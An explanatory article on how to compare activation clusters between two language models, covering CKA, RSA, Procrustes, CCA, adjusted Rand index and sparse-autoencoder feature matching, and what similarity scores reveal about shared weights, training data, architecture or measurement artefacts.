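# Whether Similar Activation Clusters in Two Models Show Shared Training Data, Shared Architecture or Coincidence

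## What does it mean for two models to cluster their activations alike?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through many intermediate calculations. Researchers can measure how alike two networks are by comparing either their outputs or the numbers these intermediate calculations produce. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the methods by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), calls the first functional similarity and the second representational similarity. Two networks can be similar in either way without being similar in the other.

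Researchers now also use representational similarity to investigate where a model came from. If two language models internally sort the same inputs into the same groups, the similarity may come from a common ancestor, shared training data or a shared design. It may also not come from anything the models share.

### Activations and the probe set

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, consists of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer. The vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a layer produces for an input is its activation for that input. The layer's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, determine how it transforms its input. Developers first set the weights to random numbers, a step called random initialization, and training then changes them gradually until the model predicts text well. Two models that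 start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if everything else about their training is the same. The 17th number in one model's activation therefore has no fixed relation to the 17th number in the other's. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) points out that two networks' activations may even be identical except for the order of their axes (the positions in the list).

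Suppose an investigator has two language models, A and B, and writes 200 short prompts: 80 about animals, 60 about arithmetic and 60 about computer code. Both models receive this same list of prompts, called the probe set. The investigator picks one layer in each model and records its activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a layer produces one vector per token. The investigator therefore also needs to choose a single vector to represent each prompt, usually the last token's vector or the average of all the token vectors.

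The result is a table for each model, with one row per prompt. A's might have 200 rows and 4,096 columns, while B's has 200 rows and 2,880 columns. These are ordinary sizes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, worked with activations of 2,880 numbers from layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Row 5 is for the same prompt in both tables, but column 5 in A's table has no counterpart in B's.

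### Clusters and centroids

An activation cluster is a group of inputs whose activations lie close together inside one model. The usual algorithm for finding clusters is k-means. The investigator chooses the number of clusters, k, which is three here. The algorithm places three starting centres among the 200 activations, assigns each activation to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its assigned activations. It repeats the last two steps until no prompt changes cluster. Each final centre is the centroid of its cluster, a vector of 4,096 numbers in A and 2,880 in B.

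The investigator runs k-means separately on A's table and B's. Suppose both runs produce one cluster of animal prompts, one of arithmetic and one of code, although the algorithm received no topic labels. The groupings differ on only a few prompts. For example, "How many legs do seven spiders have?" is in the animal cluster for A and the arithmetic cluster for B. The two models cluster their activations alike in the sense that matters here.

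Something close to this happens with real models. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, gave 36,308 Reddit comments to seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and asked each model to identify the emotion in every comment. Human annotators had sorted the comments into 27 emotions plus a neutral class. The researchers ran k-means with every k from 2 to 35, and in all seven models the cleanest separation was into two groups, which roughly followed positive and negative feeling. The split placed positive and negative comments correctly about 78 to 84% of the time, with the two classes counted equally. Iyer and colleagues did not compute a score between one model and another, so their result shows that the models share a broad division but not how closely their clusters match prompt by prompt.

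The clusters depend heavily on the investigator's choices. For the smallest of the seven models, Iyer and colleagues measured how well the clusters agreed with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They got 0.171 with the vector at the last position and 0.045 with the average over the comment's tokens. K-means also returns as many clusters as the investigator asks for, whether or not the activations fall into groups, and two models can hardly share clusters that exist only because the investigator chose that number. In the gpt-oss-20b experiment, k-means put every sentence into one of 12 clusters, whereas HDBSCAN, which can leave points unassigned, labeled 77.1% of the sentences as noise.

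### Cosine similarity

"Close together" also needs a definition. One option is ordinary straight-line distance. Another is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is 1, though the second is twice as long. The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 0.96. It is 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The measure ignores length, which suits language models if meaning lies mostly in direction. *FlashHead* (2026) gives that reason for clustering token vectors with spherical k-means, a version of k-means that uses the cosine instead of distance.

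Cosines can mislead when all the vectors share an offset. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Activations in real models have such offsets. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that the centroids of k-means clusters in one small language model, Pythia-160m, had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.362, and that subtracting the average activation reduced this to 0.002.

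Cosine similarity can compare activations within one model, but it cannot compare a prompt's activation in model A with the same prompt's activation in model B, because the two models' activation dimensions do not correspond. Scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, avoid this problem by comparing how each model relates the prompts to one another.

### Six explanations of a match

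The inference at issue is that two models share an origin because they group the same prompts alike. Its best-known technical form is a method for detecting copied models. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives 200 inputs to a "victim" model and a "suspect" model, computes their CKA score, and treats a high score as a sign that the suspect probably derives from the victim. The inference is sound only to the extent that nothing else produces high scores, and A and B could have come to match in at least six ways.

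B may be a derived model, which means it inherited A's weights. Its developer may have trained A further (fine-tuning), removed parts of it (pruning), stored its weights at lower precision (quantization) or combined them with another model's (merging). In one known case, the company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and left that out of its launch announcement, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*.

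Distillation is different because B's developer does not need access to A's weights. The developer sends A many prompts and trains B on the answers. The practice is common and often legitimate. Liu (2026) notes in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that frontier laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

Two models can have overlapping training data even if their developers had no contact, since both may have used the same public text. Pythia and RWKV-4-Pile come from separate projects and differ in architecture (the plan of a model's layers and their connections), but both learned from the Pile, a public text collection. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by their outputs, uses this pair to look for a trace of shared data. Conversely, models can share an architecture without sharing training data. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenLLaMA and Amber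 have the architecture of Meta's Llama models, but their developers trained them from scratch on other data. Models can also share a recipe, which is the rest of the training procedure, such as the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the order of the training data.

Separately trained models may also converge on similar representations because their tasks and the world they describe are alike. Prompts about spiders differ from Python code in vocabulary, grammar and purpose, and a model that predicts both kinds of text well will probably keep them apart, whoever trained it. The animal, arithmetic and code prompts are therefore an easy test, and a match on them is weak evidence of shared training data or architecture. Papers disagree about how far convergence goes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds good evidence only for agreement about which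 inputs are near neighbours, while *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement on a larger scale as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the larger-scale question as open.

Finally, the match may be an artefact of the measurement, which can give a high score even when the models are not alike. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. A corrected score, debiased CKA, was 0.001 for tables of the same size.

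Two models can cluster their activations alike because of inherited weights or distillation, as well as the usual candidates of shared data, shared architecture and coincidence. Accusations of copying depend on the first two. "Coincidence" can mean either a measurement artefact or convergence, which call for different responses. Proper measurement removes an artefact, but convergence remains because it is a real similarity, with a cause that is not evidence for or against copying. Tang and colleagues applied the corrected score to seven trained models, none derived from another, and every pair still scored between 0.61 and 0.80. These scores may partly reflect shared training data, since models with no common ancestor may have learned from much the same web pages.

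Several causes can act at once. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes experiments that varied how much two models' training sets and tasks overlapped. Each kind of overlap increased the similarity, and the two together gave the strongest trend. Outside such experiments, the causes tend to occur together. A fine-tuned copy inherits the original model's weights, and therefore its architecture and the effects of its training data. The models in the Pythia series share their data, tokenizer, training recipe and data order, so a match between two of them does not show which of these caused it.

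### Lineage, provenance and what depends on them

"Origin" can mean lineage or provenance. Lineage is descent by inherited weights. Provenance is the combination of a model's weights, its training data and any models whose outputs it was trained on. Composer 2 has Kimi K2.5 in its lineage, but its provenance also includes Cursor's own training, which the company says used about three quarters of the total computation. A distilled model can have a contested provenance and share no lineage with its teacher. Usage varies, and Tang and colleagues use "provenance" to mean something close to lineage as defined here.

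The distinction matters in practice because different rules apply to each. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that many developers publish their models' weights for others to download, run and adapt, under licences whose terms vary widely. Whether such a licence binds the maker of B depends on B's lineage. Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which developers claimed to have trained their own model but had wrapped or fine-tuned someone else's, and they proposed their method partly for third parties who review models. Many of the more prominent copying claims are instead about distillation. In July 2026, a US official alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to build Kimi K3, an allegation that China's embassy in Washington called "entirely unfounded" in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.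 Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* that no court had yet tested whether distillation is illegal.

Comparing activations is also useful when no one is being accused of anything. People sometimes ask several models the same question and trust an answer more when the models agree. But if one model was derived from another, or they learned from the same flawed text, they may make the same mistake, and agreement among three models is then little better evidence than one model's answer. Similar activations, whatever their cause, would be a warning of this but not proof, because models with similar activations can still give different answers.

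To compare activations, an investigator must run both models and record what their layers produce. This is possible with published weights but generally impossible with a closed system that returns only text. In the Kimi K3 case, Moonshot describes its model as open-weight, but only Anthropic has access to Fable's internals. Anthropic could therefore make the comparison, while an outside expert would need its cooperation.

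Where researchers have access to both models' activations, a match shows that the models treat this probe set alike, but it does not by itself show why. Interpreting a similarity score requires comparing it with the scores of reference models whose histories are known. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that learned one language and then another, uses pairs trained on the same language as the upper reference and pairs with no training data in common as the lower one. The lower pairs can still show some similarity because the task is the same. A score that is unusually high compared with such references can point to inherited weights. Attributing a match to shared training data in particular requires comparison models that share the data and little else, or evidence from outside the activations.

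## How can clusters be compared when the two models share no coordinates?

The most obvious score, the cosine between A's centroid for the animal prompts and B's, is meaningless for two separately trained models, because dimension 7 in one has no counterpart in the other and the widths may differ. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that even if a calculation did produce a number, nothing would show whether it was large.

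The numbering of a layer's dimensions is arbitrary. Swapping dimensions 7 and 12, along with the matching weights in the next layer, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note more generally in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix can be cancelled out by multiplying the next layer's weights by its inverse.

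### The rotation example

Suppose that A and B both have only two dimensions, and that B's centroids are A's turned by 90 degrees:

| Cluster | Centroid in A | Centroid in B | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Code | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |

In both models, animals and arithmetic have a cosine of 0, as do arithmetic and code, while animals and code have a cosine of −1. Comparing centroids directly across the models misses this similarity, because the cosine between A's and B's centroids for the same topic is always 0. A direct comparison would even match the wrong clusters, because A's arithmetic centroid and B's animal centroid are the same vector.

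Derived models are an exception because a fine-tuned copy usually keeps its parent's coordinates, so direct cosines between the two are informative. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from Llama-2-7B to tell truthful answers from false ones. It was about 80% accurate on activations from fine-tuned versions of that model, but only about 50%, the level of guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral-7B. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016 in size (1/√4096), so a direct cosine of 0.9 between two models of that width would need an explanation other than chance. A low cosine does not rule out copying. Pruning can change the width, and a developer can hide a copy by reordering its dimensions without affecting the model's performance.

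### Comparing tables of similarities

The rotation example suggests a remedy, which is to compare the table of similarities inside A with the table inside B. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, does this. The investigator computes the distance between the activations of every pair of prompts in A, which gives 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 distances, and does the same in B. The score is the correlation between the two lists:

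RSA(A, B) = ρ( d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ) ), over all pairs i < j

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations of prompt i in models A and B, and d is a distance. The correlation ρ is usually Spearman's, which replaces each distance with its rank.

The same calculation works on centroids, but the investigator has to know which of B's clusters corresponds to which of A's. The simplest solution is to compute each matching pair of centroids by averaging over the same prompts in both models. Three centroids also give only three distances, and a correlation between two lists of three numbers is weak evidence.

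Rotating or uniformly scaling the activations doesn't change RSA scores, as long as it doesn't affect the chosen distance. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes this property for both RSA and linear CKA. With Spearman's correlation, stretching the distances doesn't change the score either if their order stays the same, so RSA can fail to reveal that two clusters are slightly apart in one model and very far apart in the other. Investigators choose which distance and correlation to use, so two of them can get different RSA scores from the same activations.

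Linear CKA uses dot products in place of distances. The investigator first subtracts each column's average from that column, which gives centred tables X for A and Y for B. Next come the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each has 200 rows and 200 columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of prompts i and j. The score is

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( √(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²) ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F )

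where the sums run over all i and j and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first form is the ordinary cosine formula, applied to the two Gram matrices as if each were one long vector. This cosine is meaningful because row 5 and column 12 stand for the same two prompts in both models.

Rotating A's activations replaces X with XQ, where Q is a matrix with QQᵀ = I. The Gram matrix becomes XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the CKA score does not change. The score also stays the same if all of A's activations double in length, but it changes if one direction stretches relative to the others. Kornblith and colleagues argue that CKA should be sensitive to such stretching because the relative size of directions carries information. Networks they trained from different random starts had similar large principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most.

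CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so it mostly measures whether two models represent the largest differences between inputs in the same way. Two models can differ in all the subtler distinctions and still score close to 1. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions in the layer before the output, which matches the number of classes. Similarly, a high CKA on the animal, arithmetic and code prompts could come almost entirely from both models separating the three topics.

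### Neighbours and cluster membership

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local score. For each prompt i, the investigator lists the k prompts whose activations are closest to it in A, does the same in B, and counts the overlap:

mutual nearest neighbours = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)| / k

where n is the number of prompts and Nₖᴬ(i) is the list for prompt i in A. If k is 10 and the two lists share seven prompts on average, the score is 0.7. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, or about 0.05 here. The score ignores rotation, scale and the actual distances. It can miss the large-scale arrangement completely, because moving a whole cluster to the other side of the space leaves its members' neighbours unchanged as long as it stays clear of the other clusters.

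The adjusted Rand index compares the clusters themselves. It asks, for every pair of prompts, whether each model puts the two in the same cluster. Let T be the number of pairs, R the number that A puts together, C the number that B puts together, and S the number that both put together. Then

ARI = (S − E) / ( (R + C)/2 − E ), with E = RC/T

E is the value of S expected by chance for clusters of these sizes. Random groupings score about 0 on the index, and identical ones score 1. Suppose A's clusters contain 80, 60 and 60 prompts, and B's are the same except that four prompts like the one about spiders' legs are in the arithmetic cluster instead of the animal one. Then T is 19,900, R is 6,700, C is 6,636, S is 6,396 and E is about 2,234, which gives an index of 0.94.

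The index depends only on cluster membership, so it needs neither shared coordinates nor a matching between the two sets of clusters. It does not measure detail within a cluster or distances between clusters. If the arithmetic cluster is next to code in A and next to animals in B, the index is still 1 as long as the clusters have the same members. The index also depends on the clustering algorithm. Where the activations form a continuous cloud, k-means may divide it differently on each run, so a low index can be partly due to the algorithm. Running k-means twice on A and comparing the results shows how much disagreement to expect from the algorithm alone.

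### Fitting one model to the other

Another approach is to look for the transformation that best maps A's activations onto B's and to measure what remains. Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections:

minimize ‖XQ − Y‖_F over all matrices Q with QᵀQ = I

The best Q is UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. U and V are rotations or reflections, and Σ contains the singular values. In the rotation example, Q is the 90-degree turn, and no difference remains between the tables after it is applied. Procrustes ignores rotation, and it also ignores scale if the investigator first gives both tables the same overall size. When the widths differ, the investigator has to make them equal. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) pads the narrower table with zeros. Others project both tables to a common width, which the method does not specify.

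*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that CKA and Procrustes both depend on the singular values in Σ, but CKA adds up their squares and Procrustes adds up the values themselves. Suppose one singular value is 10 and the other five are each 1. The largest contributes 95% of the CKA sum and 67% of the Procrustes sum. Procrustes is therefore less likely to miss agreement in the smaller directions, though it also gives most weight to the large ones.

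Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows much more than a rotation. It finds a direction in A and a direction in B along which the prompts' positions correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair of directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is often the average of these correlations:

CCA = (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ, where p is the smaller of the two widths

CCA gives the same result under every invertible linear transformation, including one that shrinks A's most important direction to almost nothing. This is a serious weakness when there are few prompts. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if the activations are at least as wide as the number of inputs and have full rank (no input's row is a linear combination of the others), any score with this property gives the same result for every such table. With 200 prompts and thousands of dimensions, CCA would therefore give a trained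 model's activations the same score as random numbers. Linear regression from A's activations to B's has the same problem, since it can fit 200 rows perfectly with 4,096 columns.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces the problem by keeping only the main directions, for instance those that account for 99% of the variation, before running CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of a model's activations. Both reduce the influence of noise, but they miss whatever lies in the directions they discard or discount.

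Soft matching, which Wu and colleagues include in their comparison, is stricter than Procrustes because it pairs individual dimensions of A with individual dimensions of B and does not allow rotations. When the widths are equal, it amounts to finding the best reordering of the columns. It would miss the similarity between A and a copy of A rotated by 45 degrees.

### Matching sparse-autoencoder features

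Individual dimensions are hard to match partly because a single one often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that addresses this. It converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

x̂ = W′σ(Wx + b)

W, W′ and b are weights learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each position in the long list is a feature, ideally active for only one concept. Each feature's decoder vector is its column of W′, the direction the feature represents in the model's own activation space.

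Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) use such features to compare two models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They run the same text through both models and record how active each feature is on each token. For each feature in A's autoencoder, they find the feature in B's whose activity correlates most highly with it. They discard pairs that respond mainly to padding, spaces or punctuation, and keep only pairs that share at least one keyword among their five most activating tokens. In the main results, they also discard cases where several of A's features match the same feature in B.

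These steps solve the ordering problem but not the rotation problem, because the paired decoder vectors still lie in different coordinate systems. Lan and colleagues therefore put the vectors into two tables, with partners in the same row, and compare the tables with SVCCA or RSA. Each row is a feature, whereas in the other methods each row is an input. A high score means that concepts are arranged similarly in the two models. To check that the score depends on the matching, they repeat the calculation with random pairings.

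The method ignores rotation and the order of the features, but it can miss a great deal because it scores only paired features. Lan and colleagues report that discarding the punctuation pairs raised the scores significantly. A feature may also go unpaired because different autoencoders learn partly different features. Pairing features token by token requires a common tokenizer, so that both models split text in the same way. The high similarities in the main results are for pairs such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, or Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models in each pair come from the same developer and share much more than a tokenizer.

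### How two scores can disagree

Take six prompts, three about animals and three about code, and suppose for simplicity that each activation is a single number:

| Model | Animal 1 | Animal 2 | Animal 3 | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

Both models separate the topics widely, but the positions of the second and third prompts within each topic are swapped in B. Linear CKA is 0.999, and the adjusted Rand index for two clusters is 1. RSA with straight-line distances and Spearman's correlation is 0.73. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is 0, because no prompt has the same closest neighbour in both models. All four numbers are correct, but the first two mostly reflect the gap between the topics, while the last depends only on the order of prompts within each topic.

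CKA can also fall below 1 when RSA and mutual nearest neighbours are both 1. If four prompts lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in A and at 0, 1, 10 and 100 in B, the six distances between them have the same order in both models, so RSA and mutual nearest neighbours are both 1. But CKA is 0.90, because B stretches the long distances more than the short ones. Shi and colleagues derive a general rule that when disagreement is small, 1 − CKA is roughly the sum of two terms, one for stretching that preserves the order of the distances, which does not affect neighbour overlap, and one for everything else.

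A rise in one score therefore does not show that two models have become more alike in every respect, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* cautions. In a dispute, someone with a stake in the outcome could also choose the score that suits them. Khaous and Wisniewski cite Davari and colleagues (2023), who found that they could manipulate CKA to reach arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

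### Which scores track known differences

Researchers test the scores on networks whose differences they already know. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they then looked for the most similar layer in another. The correct match is the layer at the same position, which guessing would find about one time in ten. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the methods based on CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. This result gave researchers a strong reason to use CKA, but it does not hold for every architecture. On Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, all the scores did clearly better than chance, and one version of CCA was among the best.

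Results were less favourable in a broader benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which put 24 similarity measures through six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two tests check whether models with lower similarity scores also differ more in their accuracy or their individual predictions. Three check whether pairs of models from the same group score higher than pairs from different groups. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably a planted clue indicated the answer, or how much the researchers had altered the training inputs. The last test checks whether similarity falls as the distance between two layers of the same model increases.

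These are some of the results for BERT, an older language model, on judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. "Jaccard" is a neighbour-overlap score that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list.

| Measure | Differences in predictions | Random labels | Planted clue | Altered inputs | Layer distance |
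|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

CKA is better than Jaccard at separating the models trained on random labels, but worse at detecting reliance on the planted clue. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but scores 0.11 on the same test with ResNet18, an image model, where CKA scores 0.87. Across all the tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a similar score computed from distances instead of dot products.

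That recommendation is of limited use for questions of origin. None of the six tests checks whether one model inherited another's weights. The benchmark's newest language models are all fine-tuned from the same SmolLM2 checkpoint (a saved set of weights), so every pair has a common ancestor, and the tests concern the differences between them. None of the 24 measures compares cluster assignments either, so the benchmark has no result for the adjusted Rand index.

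All the scores so far compare a single layer from each model. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers of each model before comparing. They rescale each layer's table of similarities so that it describes a random walk from input to input, then multiply the tables together. For the SmolLM2 models, the combined version of distance correlation correlated at 0.74 with differences in predictions, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary version and 0.52 for CKA. For BERT on the same test, however, combining layers lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.38. They concede that their scores, like the others, do not perform consistently well.

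Wu and colleagues address a question closer to the one here, whether similarity scores can be used to identify a model's family. They compared 35 image models from six families, which differed in architecture or in whether the models learned from labeled pictures. For each score they computed d′, the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. RSA reached 3.95, soft matching 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and linear regression 2.02. Fitting methods with more freedom separated the families less well. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports the same pattern and suggests it may arise because the information a linear map can extract varies less across families than the geometry does.

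RSA ranks first in this comparison, although Klabunde and colleagues did not find that it stood out. The two benchmarks measure different abilities, since one mostly tests for differences between models of the same architecture and the other for differences between families. The comparison shows that some scores are sensitive to architecture and training method, but it does not show whether any can detect shared data, because all 35 image models were trained on the same dataset, ImageNet-1K.

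Even a permissive score can be informative with suitable reference models. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built Transformers by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six designs sort the list and two count its entries, and each design has 100 variants with different weights. To compare two models, Sun and Toneva use a score based on linear maps to test whether each model is closer to a variant of itself than to the other model. A result of 1 means that the other model is indistinguishable from a variant by this score, and 0 means that it is always distinguishable. The sorting designs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting designs.

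The method also separated real models by family. On the task of working out who receives an object in a sentence, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored an average of 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found that the families solve this task differently. But they also differ in training data and training recipe, so the result does not show which difference lowered the score.

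The choice of inputs may matter more than the choice of score. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech, most of them from neural networks, with the acoustic arrangement of vowels measured directly from recordings in 15 languages. Pretrained models reproduced this arrangement better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545. That difference moved by 0.146 on average when they changed which vowels they compared but kept the number fixed, and by only 0.005 when they increased the number of vowels from five to 28. RSA, CKA and Procrustes, each on its own scale, gave differences in the same direction and of roughly the same size.

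Each row in that experiment was an average over many recordings of a vowel, so the investigators had to choose both the recordings and how to group them. Comparing centroids requires the same two choices, while comparing prompt by prompt requires only choosing the prompts. If the finding carries over from speech to text, replacing the 60 arithmetic prompts with 60 recipes could change the match between A and B more than replacing CKA with RSA would.

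## How high can a similarity score be when nothing is shared?

Two models with nothing in common can get a similarity score close to 1. Four things can cause this: an offset that all of a model's activations share, a probe set that is small compared with the width of the layers, a search for the best-matching pair of layers, and a probe set that almost any model would sort the same way. The first three are artefacts with standard corrections. The fourth is harder to correct because the similarity is real, but it comes from the prompts rather than the models' histories.

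### A shared offset

A shared offset raises cosines even between vectors that are otherwise at right angles. The cosine of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0, but adding (10, 10) to both raises it to

(11 × 10 + 10 × 11) / (√221 × √221) = 220/221 ≈ 0.995

Subtracting (10, 10) would bring the cosine back to 0, but in practice the investigator does not know the offset and estimates it by averaging the activations over the probe set. This works only if the probe set is varied. If it also contains (−1, 0) and (0, −1), shifted in the same way, the average is (10, 10). With only the first two vectors, the average is (10.5, 10.5), and subtracting it gives a cosine of −1 instead of 0.

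Such offsets produce high cosines in language models, an effect researchers call anisotropy. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) defines anisotropy as the expected cosine between the activations of randomly chosen tokens, which would be 0 if activations pointed in all directions equally often. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that, for several kinds of data, the average cosines in Transformers are far too high to come from random directions.

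*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports near-identical states for unrelated text in Mamba, a language model that compresses what it has read into a running state. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.9999. In the first eight dimensions, the states for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. Averaging the same model's token outputs instead gave a mean similarity of 0.453, and the scores varied widely between pairs. An investigator who looked only at the final states might conclude that the model could not distinguish between the sentences.

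A few very large dimensions can produce most of a high cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* splits the cosine of two activations u and v into one contribution per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and finds that a small number of "rogue" dimensions dominate the total. Suppose one dimension out of 4,096 is always 100 and each of the others is randomly 1 or −1. Two such activations have only the large dimension in common, but their cosine is about 100² / (100² + 4,095) = 0.71.

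Subtracting the average removes a large dimension that is constant, but not one that varies from prompt to prompt. If the large dimensions of two models both rose with prompt length, for example, the models could get a high CKA mainly for that reason.

An offset can also inflate comparisons between models if the investigator skips the centring step. Suppose two models have unrelated tables of cosines, and the entries in each table have a mean of 0.453 and a standard deviation of 0.328, as for the averaged Mamba outputs. If the investigator leaves out the diagonals and treats each table as one long vector, without centring, the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.453² / (0.453² + 0.328²) = 0.66. With the final states it would be nearly 1. CKA avoids this because it centres the activations first, and RSA with straight-line distances avoids it because the offset cancels when one activation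 is subtracted from another. The offset can affect both RSA and mutual nearest neighbours if the investigator uses cosines without centring.

### Few inputs and many dimensions

Tang and colleagues found high CKA between tables of random numbers. Centring does not prevent this second artefact. A short calculation predicts its size.

Let X and Y be two tables with n rows and d columns, filled with independent Gaussian random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products of independent numbers, so its average is 0 and its average square is d. The same is true of L = YYᵀ.

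The numerator of CKA is the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ. The n diagonal terms are each about d², while the off-diagonal terms average 0 because the tables are independent. The total is about nd². The denominator contains the sum of Kᵢⱼ², which is about nd² from the diagonal and n(n − 1)d from the rest, or roughly nd(d + n) altogether. The sum for L is the same, so

expected CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(d + n)) = d / (d + n)

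With n = 200 and d = 8,192, this is 8,192 / 8,392 = 0.976, the value Tang and colleagues measured. The score is high because each row has a large dot product with itself in both tables. When there are many more dimensions than rows, these self-comparisons outweigh all the other comparisons.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version for tables of different widths, which they take from earlier work by Smilde and colleagues:

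expected CKA ≈ d₁d₂ / √( (d₁² + (n + 1)d₁)(d₂² + (n + 1)d₂) )

When the widths are equal, this becomes d / (d + n + 1), which is almost the same as the result above. For tables the size of A's and B's, with 200 rows and widths of 4,096 and 2,880, the general formula gives 0.94. An investigator would need about 37,000 prompts to bring the chance score for two tables of width 4,096 down to 0.1. Because the chance score rises with width, a wide model can look more similar to B than a narrow one does solely because it is wider.

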